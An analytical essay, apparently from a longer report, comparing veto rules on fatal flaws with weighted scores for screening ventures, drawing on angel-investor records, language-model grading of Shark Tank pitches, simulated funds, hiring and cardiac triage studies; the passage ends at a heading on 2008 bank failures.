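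Many of the early rejections had nothing to do with the quality of the venture. The gatekeeper turned away 171 proposals mainly because they were in the wrong industry, 102 because of their location, and 79 because of their size, their stage or the group's investment policy. A spa or a daycare centre may be an excellent business and still not interest a group that invests in technology. These rejections were vetoes, since no strength would have made the spa eligible, but the reason for them was a poor fit with the group's own plans.

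Among the proposals that passed the first step but failed later, the main reason concerned the product or business model in 39 percent of cases, the market strategy in 30 percent, finance in 13 percent and the quality of the team in 10 percent. Carpentier and Suret counted the first reason in each file as the main one. Even an investor who weighed everything and decided narrowly against a venture may write down only one reason, because a rejection letter doesn't need more.

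The group's stated reasons for rejection may understate how much founders' experience mattered. Lack of experience was the main reason for only six rejections, yet none of the 24 entrepreneurs without experience in their industry received funding. At the overall funding rate for proposals that survived the first step, about two of them would have. Thirteen of the 15 funded ventures had entrepreneurs with more than ten years in the industry.

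Market-related reasons accounted for 42 percent of rejections among entrepreneurs without industry experience and 14 percent among those with extensive experience. Carpentier and Suret attribute this to the quality of the proposals. Entrepreneurs who don't know an industry tend to describe its market poorly, and investors reject their proposals for that reason. If this explanation is right, a "fatal flaw" in market strategy can be a symptom of inexperience, even when nobody mentions inexperience as a reason.

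The members also behaved less like the Dragons once they took an interest in a venture. They rejected only 18 of the 636 proposals during or just after a presentation. Another 39 failed during a detailed analysis, in which members tried to clarify and correct the weaknesses they had seen. These failures came on average 74 days after the long presentation. Twelve proposals failed at the screening step because the entrepreneurs would not lower their valuation, so the members evidently thought a lower price could have made those ventures acceptable.

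### Coaching entrepreneurs on the eight factors

If many fatal flaws are things an entrepreneur has failed to show, coaching should remove some of them. The researchers offered sessions on the eight factors to entrepreneurs due to appear in the next season of *Dragons' Den*. Over 90 percent of the entrepreneurs found the sessions helpful, according to *How Can You Attract Angel Investors to Your Business?* The number of ventures that passed the first stage almost doubled, and total funding tripled.

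The researchers had no comparison group, so it is impossible to tell how much of this was due to the coaching. Maxwell and Lévesque acknowledge that entrepreneurs in later seasons had watched earlier seasons, which affected who auditioned, how they behaved and whom the producers chose. One of the two also helped design the selection process. Offering the coaching to a random half of the entrepreneurs would have given a much clearer answer.

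Even if coaching caused the whole improvement, that would count against the idea of a fatal flaw. A few sessions can teach an entrepreneur to bring sales figures or to sign up a customer before the recording, but they can't turn a $2 million market into a $20 million one. The more effective the coaching was, the more of the Cs must have reflected poor preparation rather than a poor business.

Deutsch and Lévesque doubt that rejecting every venture with any of the eight flaws is efficient. They think it makes sense only if the investor has nothing to contribute but money. An angel who knows distributors can remedy a missing sales channel with a phone call, and will probably get a better deal by bringing more than money. Lévesque also co-wrote the 2011 study that identified the veto.

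### Language models as graders

Grading a venture on the eight factors used to take three people two days each and cost about $1,400. Katcharovski and Maxwell built a two-step system that uses language models to do it for less than a dollar. They collected transcripts of 600 pitches from *Shark Tank*, the American version of the programme. About 66 percent of the pitches had won a deal.

1. A language model reads the pitch and grades it on the eight factors. The grades become numbers: 10, 9 and 8 for the three levels of A, 6, 5 and 4 for B, and 2, 1 and 0 for C. A factor with no grade also gets 0.
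2. A statistical model, trained on pitches with known results, predicts "deal" or "no deal" from some or all of the grades, their total, the amount of money requested and the share of the company on offer.

The best version was right about 51 of 60 test pitches. The comparison below uses the published rates, which imply that 40 of the 60 had won a deal.

| Model | Deals identified, of 40 | Refusals identified, of 20 | Accuracy |
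|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict "deal" | 40 | 0 | 67% |
| Four combined algorithms, three factors and the total | 35 | 16 | 85% |
| CatBoost, two factors and the total | 37 | 14 | 85% |
| CatBoost, all eight factors and the total | 35 | 12 | 78% |
| Four combined algorithms, all eight factors and the total | 32 | 13 | 75% |

(CatBoost is an algorithm that combines many decision trees.) The best models clearly did better than guessing, but 85 percent is probably too high. Katcharovski and Maxwell tried many combinations of algorithms and factors, and the best result from many attempts is usually partly luck. With 60 pitches, the margin of error is also wide, from about 74 to 92 percent. When the models use all eight factors, their advantage over always predicting "deal" shrinks from 11 pitches to between five and seven.

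In another test, the system with the eight-factor framework correctly predicted whether a pitch had won a deal for 24 of 31 pitches (77.4 percent). Plain GPT-4 was correct for 18 (58.1 percent). Always predicting "deal" would have matched plain GPT-4's score, since 18 of the pitches had won one.

This result may show that the framework improves predictions, as Katcharovski and Maxwell argue, but the framework wasn't the only difference. Their system was trained on the results of other *Shark Tank* pitches, while plain GPT-4 had no such training for the task. The prompt also asked GPT-4 whether an investor *should* fund the company, not whether the investors on the programme did, so some of its 13 errors may have been sound recommendations that didn't match the investors' decisions. A fairer test would train the same statistical model on ratings that GPT-4 produced without the eight factors.

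Accurate grades matter more for a veto than for a total. Katcharovski and Maxwell compared four OpenAI models with three trained students on the same 31 pitches. Totals from the best model, GPT-4.1-mini, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the students' totals. But GPT-4 graded supply chain, the factor that replaces route to market in this version, an average of 3.2 points higher than the students did, and barriers to entry 2.5 points higher. A three-point error turns a C+ into a B, which would hide a fatal flaw while adding only three points to a total out of 80.

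Newer models may grade more accurately without improving predictions of deals. GPT-4.1-mini's grades matched the students' more closely than GPT-4's did, but the best predictions from each model's grades were equally accurate, and those from GPT-4's grades identified more of the refusals.

### Is there a veto in the Shark Tank results?

Katcharovski and Maxwell's results don't support their assumption that the factors are non-compensatory and that investors say yes only if no factor has a fundamental flaw. The most important input to their best model was the total of all eight grades, with a weight of 0.195, followed by financial expectations at 0.158 and the amount requested at 0.148. A total is a compensatory score, since seven grades of A+ and one C+ add up to 72, the same as eight grades of A.

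The importance of the total doesn't refute the veto either. A fatal flaw lowers the total, so the total would help predict deals even if investors rejected every venture with a C. Some of the algorithms can also learn a cutoff for a single factor without being given one. The missing comparison is with the rule that the theory implies, which predicts "no deal" if any grade is a C and "deal" otherwise.

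One of the published errors suggests that this rule would make mistakes. GPT-4 gave a total of 27 to a pitch that won a deal. Eight grades of B− or better would add up to at least 32, so at least one of the eight must have been a C or missing. This is a counterexample to a veto based on GPT-4's grades, but not necessarily to one based on the investors' own judgments, since the students gave the same pitch 41 points and the entrepreneur may not have mentioned one of the factors.

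As a first check, Katcharovski and Maxwell could take a few minutes to count, in the existing data, how many of the pitches that won a deal had at least one C. About 400 of the 600 pitches won a deal, and a strict veto implies that none of those had a fatal flaw. If more than a handful had a C, either the grades are unreliable or the investors don't use a strict veto on these eight factors.

A decisive test would compare pitches that have the same total but different lowest grades, such as these two.

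| Pitch | Eight grades as numbers | Total | Lowest | Weighted score with equal weights predicts | Veto predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 48 | 6 | same chance as the uneven pitch | may get a deal |
| Uneven | 9, 8, 8, 6, 6, 5, 5, 1 | 48 | 1 | same chance as the even pitch | no deal |

If uneven pitches win deals about as often as even ones, strengths compensate for the flaw. If they almost never win deals, investors are treating the flaw as a veto. A rate in between would suggest that low grades count for more than a simple total allows, as they do in a geometric mean. Investors could also produce a difference in success rates by weighting the grades unequally, so the researchers should first use other pitches to estimate the weights and then match pitches on the weighted total.

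The graders would have to see only the part of the pitch before any investor responds, or their grades would be circular, as the *Dragons' Den* grades were. Several graders should agree on each C, because a mistaken C makes a strict veto look lenient. Ideally, the episodes would have aired after the language model was trained, since it may have read about the results of older ones. Plain GPT-4's score of 58.1 percent suggests that it made little use of any such knowledge, but a model that has to predict the result might use more.

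### A deal is not a success

Even a decisive test of this kind would show only how investors choose. The 85 percent accuracy measures how often the model agrees with the investors on *Shark Tank*, and a model trained on their decisions will also reproduce their mistakes. Katcharovski and Maxwell cite the 80.9 percent accuracy from the Canadian inventions as evidence that the factors predict success as well. That figure comes from a different form and set of projects, so it can't show that the *Shark Tank* model picks good companies.

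A model can predict investors' decisions perfectly and still forecast success poorly. Suppose, as an invented example, that eight of the 40 test ventures that won a deal eventually succeed, as do two of the 20 that didn't. A model that predicted every deal and rejection correctly would be 100 percent accurate about the investors' decisions. Used as forecasts of success, the same predictions would be right about eight successes and 18 failures, or 43 percent of the 60 ventures. If the investors had rejected the other two successes because of a single flaw, the model would have predicted both rejections, and both would count as correct predictions of the investors' decisions.

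Following the ventures for longer would not completely solve the problem, because a deal brings money and advice that may improve a company's chances. Researchers can compare a veto with a weighted score more fairly by applying both to the same ventures, using the same grades and the same record of later outcomes.

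## When does a simple veto rule beat a weighted score on the same ventures?

Researchers have shown repeatedly that simple rules can predict better than complicated ones, but most of the evidence is for rules that count how many criteria are met. Writers on the subject often conflate this finding with the claim that vetoes predict better than sums, which it doesn't show. Counting how many of eight criteria a venture passes is very simple, but it is compensatory unless the venture must pass all eight. A veto rule can be fairly complicated, for example if it sets eight minimums and each is estimated from past deals.

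### Why cruder weights can predict better

A fund that estimates weights from its past deals fits them partly to luck. If two ventures with weak patents happened to do well, patents will get too little weight. Statisticians use the term variance for this kind of error, which changes from one sample to the next. Bias is the error that comes from a rule's own assumptions, such as that all criteria matter equally, and more data does not remove it. A simpler rule usually has more bias and less variance, so it can predict better when the sample is small or luck plays a large part.

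Suppose a venture's return depends on luck and eight uncorrelated criteria, each measured in standard deviations from its average. Four criteria have a true weight of 1.2 and the other four have a true weight of 0.8. Luck adds noise with a variance of 25, so the criteria explain about a quarter of the variance in returns. One investor gives every criterion a weight of 1, and another estimates the weights by regression on 100 past ventures.

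| Weights | Average squared error on the 100 past ventures | Average squared error on new ventures |
|---|---|---|
| True | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Equal | 25.3 | 25.3 |
| Estimated | 23.0 | 27.0 |

The estimated weights do best on the past ventures and worst on new ones because they overfit, which means they fit some of the noise in the past data. Equal weights add only 0.3 in bias, while estimating eight weights adds about 8 × 25 / 100 = 2 in variance. The estimated weights would need about 625 past ventures to match equal weights, far more than most funds ever back. But if one criterion had a true weight of 4.5 and the other seven had 0.5, equal weights would add 14 in bias, and 100 past ventures would be more than enough for the estimated weights to do better.

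A veto can be overfitted too. Suppose a fund looks through its five past successes for a flaw that none of them had. If half of all ventures have a certain harmless flaw, all five successes will lack it by chance 1 time in 32. If the fund checks for 37 independent flaws this common, matching the number of criteria on the Canadian form, there is a 69 percent chance that at least one will look fatal. Rarer flaws are even more misleading, because a harmless flaw that affects one venture in ten will be absent from all five successes 59 percent of the time.

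### Correlated criteria

Exact weights matter less when ventures that are strong on one criterion tend to be strong on the others. With four criteria weighted 4, 3, 2 and 1, the weighted total has a correlation of 0.91 with a plain sum if the criteria are uncorrelated. If every pair of criteria has a correlation of 0.5, that figure rises to 0.98, and the two totals rank most ventures in nearly the same order. Robyn Dawes made the general case for crude weights, such as equal ones, in a 1979 paper on "the robust beauty of improper linear models".

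*On heuristic and linear models of judgment* (Hogarth and Karelaia, 2006) describes a simulation by Fasolo and colleagues in which equal and unequal weights gave much the same results when the attributes were positively correlated. When the attributes were negatively correlated, equal weighting did worse if it left some of them out. Negative correlation is likely among an investor's finalists, because once ventures with low totals have been rejected, a survivor with a weak team probably has a strong market. The choice of rule may therefore matter more late in the selection than at the start.

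### When one criterion dominates

Martignon and Hoffrage proved that take-the-best makes the same choices as a linear rule when the weights fall steeply enough. To find out how much such a match between rule and task helps, Hogarth and Karelaia calculated how often various rules would pick the better of two options from a few cues. They compared the results with human judgments from 77 papers, which covered 252 tasks and about 5,000 participants.

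In the three-cue tasks with enough published detail, a perfect linear rule would have been right 81 or 82 percent of the time. Equal weights came close, at 80 percent, when the cues were equally important. They were also the best simple rule when importance varied moderately, at 77 percent. Take-the-best did best, also at 77 percent, when the weights were steep enough to be non-compensatory. People, modelled as if they were weighting the cues, averaged about 70 percent across all the tasks. They lost accuracy by choosing poor weights and by applying them inconsistently.

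The advantage of take-the-best depends on knowing which cue matters most. When Hogarth and Karelaia put the cues in random order, the rule did no better than the average participant. This seriously limits the rule for investors, who disagree about which criterion matters most.

These results support one-reason rules where one criterion dominates. They don't test a veto, because someone who must choose between two options never has to decide whether either is acceptable.

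### A simulated venture fund

*Picking Profitable Investments* (Woike, Hoffrage and Petty, 2014) compared rules for accepting or rejecting ventures. The researchers used simulated business plans because they knew of no random sample of real ones with known results. In each simulated fund, an investor judged 1,024 plans, each described by eight yes/no criteria, and one plan in five would succeed. The investor started with the results of 64 earlier plans and learned the result of each new one after a delay. The researchers ran 100 funds for each set of conditions.

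A successful investment paid back 1.5 times the stake and a failed one lost everything, so an investor needed two successes in every three investments to break even. These terms are closer to a risky loan than to a venture with a possible tenfold payoff, and they should favour strict rules. Each fund used one of four strategies.

- Equal weighting counts the favourable criteria. It invests if more than two thirds of the known plans with the same count succeeded.
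- Logistic regression estimates a separate weight for each criterion.
- CART, a standard tree-building algorithm, keeps splitting the known plans on whichever criterion best separates successes from failures. With enough data it can imitate any rule on yes/no criteria.
- The fast-and-frugal tree's first exits lead to rejection, because most plans fail.

In the standard condition, the criteria declined steadily in importance.

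| Strategy | Average number of investments | Return per investment | Share that succeeded | Successes found, of about 205 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weighting | 93 | +27% | 85% | 79 |
| Logistic regression | 158 | +21% | 81% | 127 |
| CART | 147 | +11% | 74% | 109 |
| Fast-and-frugal tree | 2 | −52% | 32% | fewer than 1 |

(The last two columns follow from the other figures.)

Woike and colleagues ranked equal weighting first because it earned the most per investment. Regression earned about a third more in total, since it found many more of the successes. The better measure depends on how much money the fund has. Venture capital firms typically back 1 to 3 percent of the deals they receive, or 10 to 30 out of 1,024, so return per investment is probably the better measure for them. Equal weighting would also help them because it learns quickly, reaching its full performance after 5 to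 20 investments, while CART lost money at first.

The ranking changed with the relative importance of the criteria.

| | Equal importance | Steady decline | Steep decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best return per investment after learning | equal weighting | equal weighting | fast-and-frugal tree |
| Investments: equal weighting | 94 | 93 | 83 |
| Investments: logistic regression | 128 | 158 | 182 |
| Investments: CART | 126 | 147 | 182 |
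| Investments: fast-and-frugal tree | 2.5 | 2.0 | 104 |

With a steep decline, equal weighting came last and the tree earned nearly the maximum possible gain of half the stake per investment. But the tree made only 104 investments, so it could have found at most about half of the successes. After learning, CART's return per investment was only about 7 percent lower than the tree's, and it made 182 investments, so it probably earned considerably more in total.

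The number of criteria mattered less. Equal weighting earned almost the same per investment with 6, 10 or 12 criteria as with 8, although it led to more frequent investment when there were more criteria. Regression did better with few criteria while it was learning, but with many once it had learned. CART did worse with each added criterion, because the number of possible trees grows much faster than the number of past plans. The fast-and-frugal tree failed with any number of criteria when their importance declined only steadily.

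### What the simulation shows about vetoes

The tree's failure is weak evidence against vetoes. The researchers let it use a criterion as a reason to invest only if more than two thirds of the plans that passed that criterion had succeeded. When no single criterion was that informative, investors using the tree hardly ever invested. An investor with a veto on every criterion instead invests when a plan passes them all.

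Equal weighting is a better test, because it becomes that veto when the required count is eight. Investors who used it could demand a perfect score, and would have done so if only perfect plans had succeeded often enough. Only one of the 256 possible profiles is perfect, so their 93 investments almost certainly included many plans that failed at least one criterion. They learned to tolerate flaws even though false acceptances were expensive, which counts against a veto on all eight criteria, at least in the simulated world.

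However, that world contained no fatal flaws in the sense of the multiplicative model. In all three environments, a weighted sum of the criteria plus a random error determined whether a plan succeeded. A score with the right weights was therefore always the best possible rule, and another rule could win only by learning more easily from limited data. The tree won in the steep environment because it quickly found the few criteria that mattered. The simulation supports the claim that simple rules can beat complex ones, but it can't show whether a veto would win where one failed part ruins the rest.

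### Learning only from accepted deals

In the standard condition, investors learned how every plan turned out, including those they had rejected. Real investors often don't learn what happened to the plans they rejected, so Woike and colleagues ran a second version in which the funds added only their own investments to the original 64 plans.

All the strategies that had made money did worse. After the learning phase, the success rate of investments fell from 86.6 to 82.7 percent with equal weighting and from 83.3 to 78.7 percent with regression. CART no longer made a profit on average. The funds had fewer cases to learn from, and those cases were unrepresentative because they included only plans that had already looked good. The simulation doesn't separate the effects of these two causes.

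Vetoes make this problem worse. Suppose six of the original 64 plans share a harmless flaw. With a success rate of 20 percent, there is a 26 percent chance that all six failed. An investor who concludes that the flaw is fatal will never fund another plan with it, and so will never learn from their own investments that they were wrong. An investor using a weighted score would still fund some plans with the flaw if they were strong elsewhere, and would eventually see some succeed. Following up rejected ventures removes much of this disadvantage, and Woike and colleagues advise investors to look for information beyond their own portfolios.

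### Fifty-two invented product ideas

Jetter and Albar compared simple rules with regression on 52 invented product ideas, 21 of them successes and 31 failures. Each idea had up to seven ratings, from "poor" to "very good". One rule, called elimination by aspects, looks at four criteria, accepts an idea with at least two good ratings, and rejects one with two that are poor or unknown, so it is not a strict veto. The tallying rule adds two points for a very good rating and one for a good rating, subtracts one for a poor rating, and accepts any idea with a positive total.

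The last three rows of the table are calculated from the ratings in the paper's appendix.

| Rule | Successes accepted, of 21 | Failures rejected, of 31 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, four criteria | 16 | 27 | 82.7% |
| Regression, seven criteria | 15 | 27 | 80.8% |
| Tallying | 17 | 23 | 76.9% |
| Regression, profitability only | 16 | 23 | 75.0% |
| Elimination by aspects | 12 | 24 | 69.2% |
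| Take-the-best, as scored | 19 | 10 | 55.8% |
| Take-the-best, as described | 18 | 17 | 67.3% |
| Strict veto: reject any idea with a "poor" | 7 | 28 | 67.3% |
| Reject everything | 0 | 31 | 59.6% |

Take-the-best did worst, below even a rule that rejects everything. But its published decisions don't follow the rule as the paper describes it. An idea with neutral profitability should be judged next on risk and rejected if that rating is poor, but the appendix lists such ideas as accepted. Applied as described, take-the-best gets 35 ideas right instead of 29.

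The strict veto also gets 35 right, five fewer than tallying. Of the 10 ideas it accepts, 70 percent succeed, compared with 68 percent of the 25 that tallying accepts. The veto therefore accepts ten fewer successful ideas, while raising the success rate by only two percentage points.

This study is weak evidence, though it looks like the direct comparison that the other studies lack. Jetter and Albar made up the ideas for illustration and decided which ones succeeded by judging how plausible success was, given the ratings. An idea with mostly good ratings became a success, and where success and failure seemed equally likely, they chose at random. Tallying counts good and bad ratings, which is close to how they assigned the outcomes, so it was bound to do well. They say the study can't identify the best rule for real projects.

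The regressions also had an advantage because, according to the paper, their weights were based on the same illustrative data. However, the published fit statistics imply about 103 projects instead of 52, so it is unclear which data produced the weights. With all seven criteria, a more attractive market *lowers* the predicted chance of success, which suggests that the weights partly reflect chance or overlap between criteria. Jetter and Albar attribute the better result with four criteria to a "less is more" effect, but the difference is one idea, and the effect is supposed to appear in new cases.

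### Formulas against investors

In the study with real ventures, *The potential of actuarial decision models*, Zacharakis and Meyer (2000) compared formulas with people. They asked venture capitalists to predict whether each of 50 ventures would succeed or fail. (Their abstract gives 53 participants, while Åstebro and Koehler's summary gives 51.) A model based on the factors that venture capitalists consider most important beat all but one participant, who tied with it. A model from an earlier study of 36 high-technology ventures beat more than half of the participants.

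Woike and colleagues report that Zacharakis and Meyer tried two sets of weights for the investors' factors, one fitted to earlier data and one equal. The equal weights were clearly better at picking successful ventures than the fitted weights or the investors, which agrees with the simulation. Both models add up the factors, so the study doesn't test a veto.

The models also had a low standard to beat, because the investors' average accuracies, given earlier, are below the 50 percent that coin tosses would achieve on yes/no forecasts. Zacharakis and Meyer attribute the models' success to consistency. A formula weights the same information the same way every time, whereas an investor who knows the entrepreneur, for example, may overlook a weak product. A fixed veto would guard against that lapse as well as a fixed weight would, so consistency is not a reason to prefer either.

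Managers' own reports are even less informative about vetoes. *Choosing among alternative new product development projects* (West, Acar and Caruana, 2020) surveyed 122 senior managers about how they screen new products. Managers who relied on rules of thumb, alone or with intuition, considered their decisions as accurate as those of managers who relied on analysis, and decided faster. The survey measured perceived accuracy and did not treat a single-flaw veto as a separate rule.

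### Choosing a whole portfolio

When a fund chooses a set of investments, the value of one may depend on the others. Kantu and Durbach (2024), in *An application of portfolio decision heuristics to support the selection of research*, tested two shortcuts for this problem with a South African research institute. Because the real ratings were confidential, they generated ratings for 24 grant proposals on 11 criteria, then looked for the best four, five or six proposals. Certain combinations of excellent proposals earned a bonus.

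The better shortcut, Added Value, repeatedly adds whichever proposal most raises the value of the whole set. It reached 99, 97 and 95 percent of the best possible value for the three sizes. The other shortcut starts with proposals that could earn a bonus and takes the highest-scoring ones first. It reached 93, 90 and 95 percent, and picked the same proposals as the institute's decision-maker did without help.

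Again, this is evidence for simple rules, not vetoes. Both shortcuts add up value, and Kantu and Durbach judge every set by a weighted sum with bonuses, so by that standard a veto can never improve on the best set.

Their data do show how little value a veto may lose. Suppose the institute required at least 50 out of 100 on every criterion except the applicant's gender, which is scored 0 or 100. Proposal 17 would drop out because it has only 40 for recognition of past work, although it belongs to the best set of every size. But the four proposals selected using Added Value all meet the requirement, and their combined value is 99 percent of that of the best set of four. A veto loses little when the pool contains good substitutes for the options it removes. If proposal 17 had been far better than the rest, the loss would have been much larger.

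### Where a veto could still win

One argument for attending to the worst score doesn't depend on any data about outcomes. *Relatively Robust Multicriteria Decisions* considers a decision-maker who believes in a weighted sum but has no idea of the weights. For any set of weights, an option's performance is its score divided by the best available score. The paper proves that the lowest value this ratio can take is

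ρ(x) = minimum over i of fᵢ(x) / fᵢ*

where fᵢ(x) is the option's score on criterion i and fᵢ* is the best score that any option has on it. In other words, the guarantee depends only on the option's relatively worst criterion.

If ventures X (9, 9, 9, 1) and Y (6, 6, 6, 6) are the only options, with legal position scored last, and the investor knows nothing about the weights, X is guaranteed only one sixth of the best available score, because legal position might deserve all the weight. Y is guaranteed two thirds, so an investor who wants the best guarantee should choose Y. But if the investor is sure that legal position deserves at most 40 percent of the weight, X is guaranteed 97 percent of the best score, and Y still only two thirds. The argument also only compares available options, so it gives no level at which to reject a venture outright.

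A stronger argument for a veto applies to flaws that are both severe and rare. Suppose 4 percent of ventures have a product that is illegal to sell. A record of 200 past ventures would include about eight of them, all failures. But even if the flaw were harmless and one venture in five succeeded, there would be a 17 percent chance that all eight failed, so the record alone isn't enough to show that the flaw is fatal.

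A fitted score handles such a flaw badly. If every venture with the flaw failed, an ordinary logistic regression has no finite best weight for it, because a more negative weight always fits the record better. The flaw therefore becomes a veto, whether it is fatal or merely coincided with eight failures. If the analyst prevents this by dropping the criterion, an illegal product may score well enough to be recommended. Equal weighting would count illegality as one fail among eight. An investor who knows the law can do better than all of these by vetoing illegal products and using a simple count for everything else.

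None of the studies above tested that combination on real ventures. Åstebro and Elhedhli's rule comes closest; it counts good marks and flaws separately but doesn't distinguish fatal flaws from minor ones. Better records exist now than when Woike and colleagues resorted to simulation. Jang and Kaplan's *Venture Capital Start-up Selection* (2025) covers one early-stage investor's decisions on more than 8,000 deals. If such records include grades given before each decision, researchers could test the rules on them directly and follow up the ventures that each rule would have rejected.

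## What do hiring, hospital triage and bank supervision show?

Hospitals and bank supervisors usually learn what happened to the cases they assessed, including the patients they sent to an ordinary bed and the banks they left alone. Employers, like investors, usually learn the outcomes only of the candidates they accept. This may be why much of the research on hiring rules relies on simulation.

### Hiring: one total or several hurdles

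Personnel psychologists call a weighted score a "composite" and a series of pass marks "multiple hurdles". Ock and Oswald (2018), in *The Utility of Personnel Selection Decisions*, compared the two on simulated applicants. The composite chose people who performed better on average, and in most conditions its overall value was also higher.

Employers choose better people with a composite score than with hurdles, mainly because every test contains some error. An applicant who misses the pass mark by one point may just have had a bad morning, but a hurdle still rules them out. In a composite, the same point lowers the total slightly, and other scores can make up for it. A hurdle also takes no account of how far above the mark an applicant scored. Hurdles are cheaper, though, because the employer can reserve the expensive tests for people who have passed the cheap ones.

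*Compensatory versus multiple-hurdle selection simulation*, in the documentation for the software package personnelSelectionUtility, gives an example of such a calculation. An employer wants to hire 100 of 500 applicants. Three assessments (cognitive ability, conscientiousness and personal background) cost $100 per applicant, and a structured interview costs $900. A difference of one standard deviation in job performance is worth $60,000.

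| | Composite | Hurdles |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | all 500 take everything; the top 100 totals are hired | the best 125 on the cheap assessments are interviewed; the best 100 interviewees are hired |
| Cost of testing | $500,000 | $162,500 |
| Hires' average performance, in standard deviations above the applicants' average | 0.586 | 0.570 |
| Value of that performance | $3.52 million | $3.42 million |
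| Value minus cost | $3.02 million | $3.26 million |

The hurdles lead by about $237,000, but that figure is unreliable. The 0.570 is an average over only 1,000 simulated hires, so its margin of error is about 0.06, much more than the gap between the two methods. A direct calculation from the same correlations gives about 0.54, which cuts the hurdles' lead to about $60,000. The composite would win if a standard deviation of performance were worth more than about $73,000, instead of the assumed $60,000. It would also win if that assumed value were annual and the hires stayed for two years.

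The first hurdle in this example is a composite, in which high cognitive ability can make up for low conscientiousness. Setting a separate pass mark on every test lowers performance more. personnelSelectionUtility's *Reproducing canonical examples from the literature* simulates four separate pass marks, intended to hire 10, 20 or 40 percent of applicants. The hires' performance averages 0.75, 0.60 and 0.42 standard deviations above the applicants' average, compared with 1.05, 0.84 and 0.58 for a composite. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the pass marks actually let through 16, 27 and 46 percent. A composite that accepted those shares would average about 0.90, 0.73 and 0.51, so a little over half of the gap remains.

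A weighted sum determines the expected result here, as in Woike and colleagues' simulated venture fund, so a well-weighted composite of all the tests is bound to choose the best people. The results show how much worse separate pass marks do than a composite when no single weakness is disqualifying, so they don't apply to a case like a surgeon without a licence. Luan, Reb and Gigerenzer (2019) argue in *Ecological Rationality* that managers hiring under uncertainty can do better with fast-and-frugal heuristics than with methods that use all the information.

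### Triage for a suspected heart attack

In *What alters physicians' decisions to admit to the coronary care unit?*, Green and Mehr (1997) set out to test a logistic instrument at a 100-bed rural hospital. Doctors used probability charts to estimate a patient's risk, then chose between the coronary care unit and a monitored nursing bed. The researchers provided the charts one week and withdrew them the next, and analysed the 89 patients admitted with suspected heart trouble that year.

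The charts made no difference to how often doctors used the unit. But use of the unit had already dropped sharply at least six months before the trial, after a conference talk explained the instrument. The doctors matched the instrument's best sensitivity and specificity with or without the charts. Green and Mehr suggest that the talk had focused attention on the relevant clinical signs, and that teaching simple strategies might work as well as calculating probabilities. The hospital had no comparison group for the earlier drop, so something else may have contributed.

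The tree that came out of this work has three questions.

1. Does the electrocardiogram show a change in the ST segment, part of the trace of each heartbeat? If so, send the patient to coronary care.
2. If not, is chest pain the main complaint? If it isn't, send the patient to a nursing bed.
3. If it is, does the patient have any of five other warning signs? If so, choose coronary care, and otherwise a nursing bed.

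In *A Signal-Detection Analysis of Fast-and-Frugal Trees*, Luan, Schooler and Gigerenzer (2011) rescored the tree on the 89 patients. Their figures imply that it identified all 15 patients who needed coronary care (a sensitivity of 100 percent), but also sent about 35 of the other 74 to coronary care (a false-alarm rate of 47 percent). They report that Green and Mehr found the tree more accurate overall than a logistic regression with eight cues.

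That result is less impressive than it sounds, because these patients' data helped build the tree. Fifteen cases are also too few to establish perfect sensitivity. A tree that missed 18 percent of such patients in the long run would still catch all 15 about one time in 20.

*Applying the Acute Ischemic Heart Disease Predictive Instrument* (Corey and Merenstein, 1987) tested the logistic instrument in a new setting and found a correlation of 0.925 between predicted and actual risk. This supports the instrument's probabilities but doesn't show how many patients a particular cutoff would miss.

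*Decision rule improves cardiac triage* reports a larger study that tested a different cardiac rule in practice. While the rule was in use, doctors sent 36 percent of patients without major complications to an observation unit or unmonitored ward, up from 21 percent before. They sent 33 of the 35 patients with major complications to coronary care or a monitored unit, compared with 8 of 9 before. The reduction in unnecessary monitoring is well supported, but nine earlier cases are far too few to show whether safety changed.

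### The exits set the balance of errors

If both early exits of the heart-attack tree led to coronary care, any one of the three signs would be enough to send a patient there. Luan and colleagues' figures imply that this change would have raised the number of false alarms from about 35 to 64 among the 74 patients who didn't need care. It couldn't have caught more patients who did need care, because the original tree had already caught all 15.

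To separate accuracy from readiness to raise the alarm, Luan and colleagues use two measures from signal-detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here H is the share of dangerous cases that the rule flags, F is the share of harmless cases that it flags, and z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means the rule separates the two groups better, and a lower c means it flags cases more readily. The original tree has a d′ of 1.90 and a c of −0.88. The version with both exits to coronary care has a d′ of 0.73 and a c of −1.47.

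The same choice arises with three warning signs in a venture. Suppose 100 of 1,000 ventures would succeed, and each sign appears in 80 percent of the ventures that would fail and 30 percent of those that would succeed, independently of the other signs. The last three columns give the total profit, in stakes, if a success pays back 1.5, 10 or 100 times the stake and a failure pays nothing.

| Reject if the venture has | Failures rejected | Successes rejected | Profit at 1.5× | Profit at 10× | Profit at 100× |
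|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| any sign | 99% | 66% | 10 | 302 | 3,389 |
| sign 1, or both 2 and 3 | 93% | 36% | −33 | 509 | 6,242 |
| sign 1, and either 2 or 3 | 77% | 15% | −166 | 554 | 8,177 |
| all three signs | 51% | 3% | −391 | 437 | 9,194 |

The rows are the four trees that check the signs in this order. The tree in the top row has a veto on every sign. It is the only profitable tree at the lowest payoff, but it earns the least at a hundredfold payoff. Each sign's accuracy is the same in every column, so the best tree depends on the payoff as well as on how well the signs predict failure.

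Every tree rejects all the ventures that the trees below it in the table reject, so both error rates move together. Luan and colleagues prove a more general result. If two trees use the same questions in the same order, the tree that raises the alarm at the first exit where they differ flags at least as many cases of each kind, whatever its later exits. A tree with one early veto can therefore be stricter than a tree with three later ones.

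The order of the questions matters only where the type of exit changes. In the all-veto tree, any order rejects the same ventures. In the two mixed trees, which question comes first affects accuracy, but swapping the second and third has no effect. In Luan and colleagues' calculations, the mixed trees generally did best with the most accurate question first.

Signal-detection theory also gives the ideal cutoff. An investor who gains g stakes from a success and loses one stake on a failure should reject a venture when the evidence is more than β times as likely to come from a failure as from a success, where

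β = g × (share that would succeed) / (share that would fail)

If one venture in ten succeeds, β is about 0.06 when a success pays 1.5 times the stake, 1 when it pays ten times and 11 when it pays a hundred times. An investor who stands to get 1.5 times the stake should reject on slight evidence of trouble, while one who stands to get a hundred times needs strong evidence to reject.

An investor would earn these profits only if it could afford every venture that passes. The all-veto tree accepts about 41 of the 1,000, and 83 percent of them succeed. The loosest tree accepts about 537, of which 18 percent succeed. A fund with money for only 40 investments would do best with the all-veto tree even at a hundredfold payoff, because it couldn't fund the extra successes that the looser trees let through.

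### Which banks failed in the 2008 crisis?

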